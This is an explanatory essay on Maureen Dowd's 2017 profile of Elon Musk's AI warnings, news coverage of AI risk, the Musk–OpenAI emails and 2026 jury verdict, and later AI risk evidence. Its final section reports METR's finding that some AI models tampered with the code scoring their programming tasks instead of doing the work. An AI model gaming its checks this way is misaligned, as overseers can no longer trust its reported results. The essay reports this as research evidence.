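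Dowd was also one of many journalists writing about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier study of 3,098 articles on AI over eleven years, more than 200 of them by the Times reporter Cade Metz. Metz also wrote the 2018 feature on the feud. If any journalist shaped how newspapers covered AI, it was more likely Metz than Dowd, who wrote one long profile. Dowd's article can fairly be credited with gathering an existing dispute into one place and giving other outlets lines to repeat.

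### Coverage after ChatGPT and its effect on readers

A far larger change in coverage came when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after that date. They used software to label the kind of situation each sentence described, such as a warning. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, while the number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842.

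Two people then read 400 of the danger sentences. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 and 31 percent of the sentences from before ChatGPT, and in 64 and 67.5 percent of those from afterwards. Much of the increase concerned fraud and other abuses, although sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled. The study does not claim that ChatGPT caused the change, and it excluded sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times.

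Extinction was a minor theme in news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify 47,731 negative effects of AI in 16,312 news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental ones. The same researchers' study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found social, economic and environmental harms in 37.3 percent of American articles. AI safety, failures and limitations appeared in 20 percent, but that category includes both poorly safeguarded chatbots and human extinction. Right-leaning American outlets tended to write about the safety category, and left-leaning ones about social, economic and environmental harms.

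Critics of stories like Dowd's often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a catastrophe. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

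The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

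The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline does not displace a reader's other worries, at least during the few minutes a survey takes. A long profile full of famous people might have a different effect. The experiments also do not settle whether editors and legislators, whose time is limited, neglect one problem for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, makes the same reservation about policy agendas and funding.

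Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The team works for advocacy and communications groups with a stake in the answer, so others need to replicate the result. If the result holds, the apocalypse in Dowd's title was better suited to attracting readers than to prompting them to act on AI.

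### Dowd's later writing on AI

Dowd interviewed Musk again in the summer of 2020 for The New York Times, and The Irish Times (2020) reprinted the piece. She writes there that Musk's friends called his campaign "Elon's crusade", which may explain the title of the 2017 article. Musk was quieter about the campaign by then, and spoke drily of "the AI warning drama game". He still predicted that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years and that things would then get "unstable or weird", but no such AI existed by mid-2025.

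Musk also told Dowd that he had owned no house in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2002 to 2017, had often slept at friends' houses, and could always stay with Google's founders, Larry Page or Sergey Brin. If he meant he could stay with Page throughout that period, this seems to conflict with his 2026 testimony that Page stopped speaking to him in December 2015.

By December 2023 Dowd had changed her mind about OpenAI, whose board had just fired Altman and rehired him within days. She recalled interviewing the founders in San Francisco in 2016, when they presented themselves as a "Praetorian guard" against runaway AI and Ilya Sutskever told her, "We are explicitly not trying to enrich ourselves." Now, she wrote, Altman cared more about investors than about peril. She was gentler with Musk, whom she called "passionate in working against rogue AI". She didn't mention that he had started his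 own AI company, xAI, earlier that year, which her readers needed to know because he was criticizing a competitor.

Dowd reprinted the profile in *Notorious*, a collection of her celebrity interviews that Harper published in March 2025, according to Kirkus Reviews. Niall O'Dowd, the founder of IrishCentral, called the profile the best essay explaining AI he had seen and said it should scare anyone who thinks about the future. He openly admires Dowd and is not an AI specialist, but his review suggests that a general reader could still learn from the piece eight years later. The portrait of Musk was more dated than the explanation of AI. Leiter, who reviewed the book for the website Theater Pizzazz, pointed out that its Musk was "not yet the president's partner in crime".

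Musk came off worse that autumn in *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look* (Dowd, 2025). Dowd tried the "companions" offered by his chatbot Grok, including a flirtatious anime girl in a corset, and predicted that they would draw lonely young men further away from other people. She also discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want international treaties to stop the race to superintelligence, enforced if necessary by bombing data centers. Dowd had met Yudkowsky in 2017, when he was studying how to make an AI that would want to keep its off switch. She wrote that Musk and Altman had both once worried about AI without a kill switch and were now "racing ahead".

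In the 2017 profile, Dowd mostly let other people argue over whether the danger was real. She later wrote in her own voice that "an Armageddon is coming" and that AI would turn on people "inadvertently or nonchalantly". That description fits Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI far better than it fits his image of AI as a demon.

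## What later accounts and court records show, 2023 to 2026

Dowd's article relied mostly on what people told her. Since then, a biographer, an old business partner of Musk's and Musk's own lawyers have retold parts of the story. The lawsuits have also revealed private emails among OpenAI's founders.

### Who warned whom at the rocket factory

At least four versions of the 2012 conversation between Musk and Hassabis at SpaceX now exist, and they differ on which man raised AI as a danger.

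In the 2017 reports on the article, the idea of Mars as a refuge from AI comes from Musk. In Isaacson's 2023 account, as extracted on Readly, Hassabis adds AI to Musk's list of disasters because machines might surpass people and "decide to dispose of us". Neither man mentions AI reaching Mars in this extract.

In the complaint that Musk filed in 2024, Hassabis is also the one who raises the danger, and Musk's growing concern dates from that talk. Musk's lawyers left out Mars, as well as his $5 million investment in DeepMind, which would have been hard to square with his alarm about a for-profit AI company.

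Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major backer, gave a fourth version to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. As UnHerd (2025) retold it, Musk and Hassabis were comparing the importance of AI and space travel when Hassabis remarked that "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", and "Elon went quiet". Isaacson also describes a silence, but he places it after a different remark and has Musk respond by investing in DeepMind. In Thiel's version, Musk eventually loses faith in Mars, a loss UnHerd links to his support for Donald Trump in 2024.

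The last link is weak because twelve years separate the lunch from the election, and Musk had said publicly in 2014 that an apocalypse would probably follow people from Earth. The longer quotations in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution* also show that Thiel was drawing an inference from a separate conversation. Over dinner in 2024, Thiel said he wanted to leave the country if Trump lost, and Musk answered, "There's nowhere to go." About two hours later, Thiel decided that Musk no longer believed in Mars as a political project. Thiel said that "the socialist U.S. government, the woke A.I." would follow the colonists, a political complaint that has little to do with extinction.

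The evidence favors Hassabis as the one who raised the danger. He gave Isaacson his account directly, and Musk's lawyers also attributed the warning to him, though they had good reason to credit their client with foresight. The lawyers had probably read Isaacson, however, so the two accounts are probably not fully independent. The differing versions may also describe different moments of one long talk. Hassabis could have raised AI, Musk could have offered Mars as the refuge, and Hassabis could have answered that AI would come too. Nobody has confirmed that order. If it is roughly right, Musk learned part of his fear of AI from a man who was trying to build it, and the usual contrast between a worried outsider and a complacent laboratory is too simple.

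In Musk's complaint, his lawyers repeated a story that one of DeepMind's investors said, after a meeting with Hassabis, that the best thing he could have done for the human race was to shoot Hassabis on the spot. They wrote only that "it has been reported," without naming the investor or the source or giving a date. The remark may have been a joke, and it is very weak evidence of what DeepMind's backers believed.

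### The emails about DeepMind and about Musk

The emails are better evidence than anyone's memory of a lunch. In the February 2016 message about salaries, Musk complained to Altman and Brockman of "extreme mental stress" and wrote that if DeepMind won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also admitted that DeepMind was making major progress, "and well they should, given the talent level over there."

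The phrase "one mind" could refer to a machine or a person. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes it alongside a later email that Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017, some months after Dowd's article came out. In that email, they described Musk as worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" and raised the same worry about Musk.

By then, according to a timeline OpenAI published, work on a program to play the video game Dota had shown the founders that they had badly underestimated how much computing power they would need. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, an optimistic estimate that was still far more than donors were giving. The founders began negotiating over a for-profit company and who would run it.

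In an email titled "Honest Thoughts", Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported the exchange. Musk had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had persuaded them that it was extremely important to him. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, they wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship and that they shared Musk's fear of one under Hassabis, so it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They also said they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgment, and they suspected that he had political motives for wanting to be chief executive.

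Musk replied that this was the final straw. The others could "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and he would stop paying until they committed themselves. His lawyers present this as loyalty to the charity. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says instead that the talks failed in September 2017 because the others refused him absolute control, and that weeks later his liaison, Shivon Zilis, told them that committing to the nonprofit would mean giving him two more board seats. But OpenAI concedes on the same page that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company, and Brockman's private notes read, "we truly want the b-corp."

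Musk left the board in February 2018, after the others had rejected his proposals to take charge of OpenAI or fold it into Tesla. In an email that December, he said OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant alongside DeepMind and Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

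Musk was not wary of holding power over AI himself, as someone who feared only its concentration should have been, and this is evidence of rivalry. But he also gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars without taking a stake, and in 2019 he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new for-profit arm. A man who sincerely thought AGI was dangerous, and who trusted nobody else with it, would have written much the same emails. It seems most likely that Musk's fear was real and that rivalry was part of how he acted on it.

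The danger in these emails, where the founders argued about which of several people might become the villain, differs somewhat from the one Musk described to Dowd, a strawberry-picking AI that ruins the world without anyone intending harm. This difference should not be given too much weight, because emails about pay and voting rights are not an obvious place to look for the fear he described to her. Still, choosing a better owner would not have fixed the strawberry picker.

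### What the jury decided

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, but the case that went to trial was one he filed in federal court that August. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury in Oakland took two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors served only as advisers, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

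OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off date for each claim. The American Bazaar gives these dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The jurors accepted the argument and, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) noted, answered only the questions on the time limits. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a charity, broken such a promise, or enriched themselves unjustly.

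Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his complaint that the court had ruled on "a calendar technicality" and never on the merits. That complaint is accurate, but he also wrote that there was "no question" that the two men had stolen a charity, which the jury did not decide. The appeal looks difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's factual findings, and the jury's finding on when Musk should have known enough to sue is a factual one. Gonzalez Rogers also said the evidence for this finding was so substantial that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

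The trial did little to settle the argument about AI itself. Musk's side called the computer scientist Stuart Russell to testify, and the judge ruled that existential risk was outside the case.

### The billion dollars in the headline

Vanity Fair's headline referred to Musk's "billion-dollar crusade". OpenAI's backers had announced commitments of $1 billion in December 2015, and Musk was largely responsible for that figure. In an email a few weeks earlier, which OpenAI published in 2024, he urged the others to announce $1 billion so that they would not sound hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

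OpenAI received far less money than its backers had pledged. Musk's complaint says he contributed more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020, while AP gave $38 million for OpenAI's "first years". The two figures may cover different periods, since the complaint's amounts for 2016, 2017 and 2018 (over $15 million, nearly $20 million and about $3.5 million) add up to roughly $38.5 million. By OpenAI's figures, reported by Fortune, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, which makes his share a third at most. His lawyers say he supplied a majority of the funding in the first several years, which could be true if other donors gave mainly later.

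When the article appeared in March 2017, Musk had given OpenAI at least $15 million and probably no more than $35 million. If the "billion" in the headline referred to the pledge to OpenAI, a group of people had made that pledge, and Musk had paid a few percent of it.

### OpenAI, the neural lace and Mars

The three remedies that the article connected with Musk's fear have not turned out as he hoped. OpenAI went furthest from the plan. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary and warned investors that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". In September 2020 it licensed its language model GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, though it had published a detailed paper on how the model worked. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing the design. In October 2025 it reorganized around a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, in which the original nonprofit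 received 26 percent and Microsoft 27 percent. By the time of the verdict, AP put its value at $852 billion, and Brockman had told the court that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. They were probably right about the cost, and Musk had said the same in 2018 when he asked for billions a year. In 2015 he had planned to restrain Google with a rival that didn't need to make a profit. But a rival large enough to do that needed money on Google's scale, and donors were not going to supply it.

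The secrecy around GPT-4 is harder to judge. In his complaint, Musk attributes it to commercial motives, not safety, and competition surely played a part. But if AI is as dangerous as he believes, secrecy may also have been the safer choice.

The neural lace is behind Musk's schedule. In 2017 he expected a useful link between brain and computer within a handful of years, but Neuralink didn't put its first implant into a person until January 2024, nearly seven years after the article. The patient, a man paralyzed below the shoulders, used it to move a cursor and play chess. The implant helped him greatly, but it gave him something like the use of a computer mouse, which is barely a start on Musk's goal of helping healthy people keep pace with superintelligent machines.

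Musk's plans for Mars have also slipped. He wrote in April 2025 that SpaceX's Starship rocket would "hopefully" leave for Mars at the end of 2026, and the following month he told Fox News that a colony there was essential to the long-term survival of civilization, UnHerd reported. Those statements are hard to reconcile with Thiel's claim that Musk had stopped believing in Mars in 2024. But in February 2026 Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which he thought would take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. A Mars settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth remains a distant prospect.

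### xAI and the evidence on loss of control

After the article, Musk added a fourth response to the danger by launching his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. In March of that year, he also signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Asked under cross-examination in April 2026 whether xAI had trained its chatbot Grok on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique known as distillation, he answered, "Partly." By September the company was called SpaceXAI. Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that it had resolved an antitrust dispute with Apple while its claims against OpenAI continued.

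Musk still talks about the danger much as he did in 2017. Testifying in April 2026, he warned that AI could kill everyone. Hassabis and Altman expressed a similar concern in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The three men therefore disagree less about the risk itself than their quarrels suggest, and their companies all went on building more capable systems.

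In 2017 the argument that people could lose control of AI relied mostly on thought experiments. There is now some direct evidence for it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has reported that some models given programming tasks tampered with the code that scored them instead of doing the work. The boat-racing program had a similar fault, but it could only play a game, while these models can write and run software. Musk's fear therefore has more support than it did in 2017, but the evidence has not shown that such a system could keep people from regaining control, which his scenario also requires.

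Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has judged that its own models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. The company has an interest in reaching that conclusion. If the judgment is right, it is evidence against the view, held by some in 2017, that catastrophe was only a few years away. It is weaker evidence that the problem was imaginary, since a model may be safe only because it cannot yet do much harm, and that protection will shrink as models improve.
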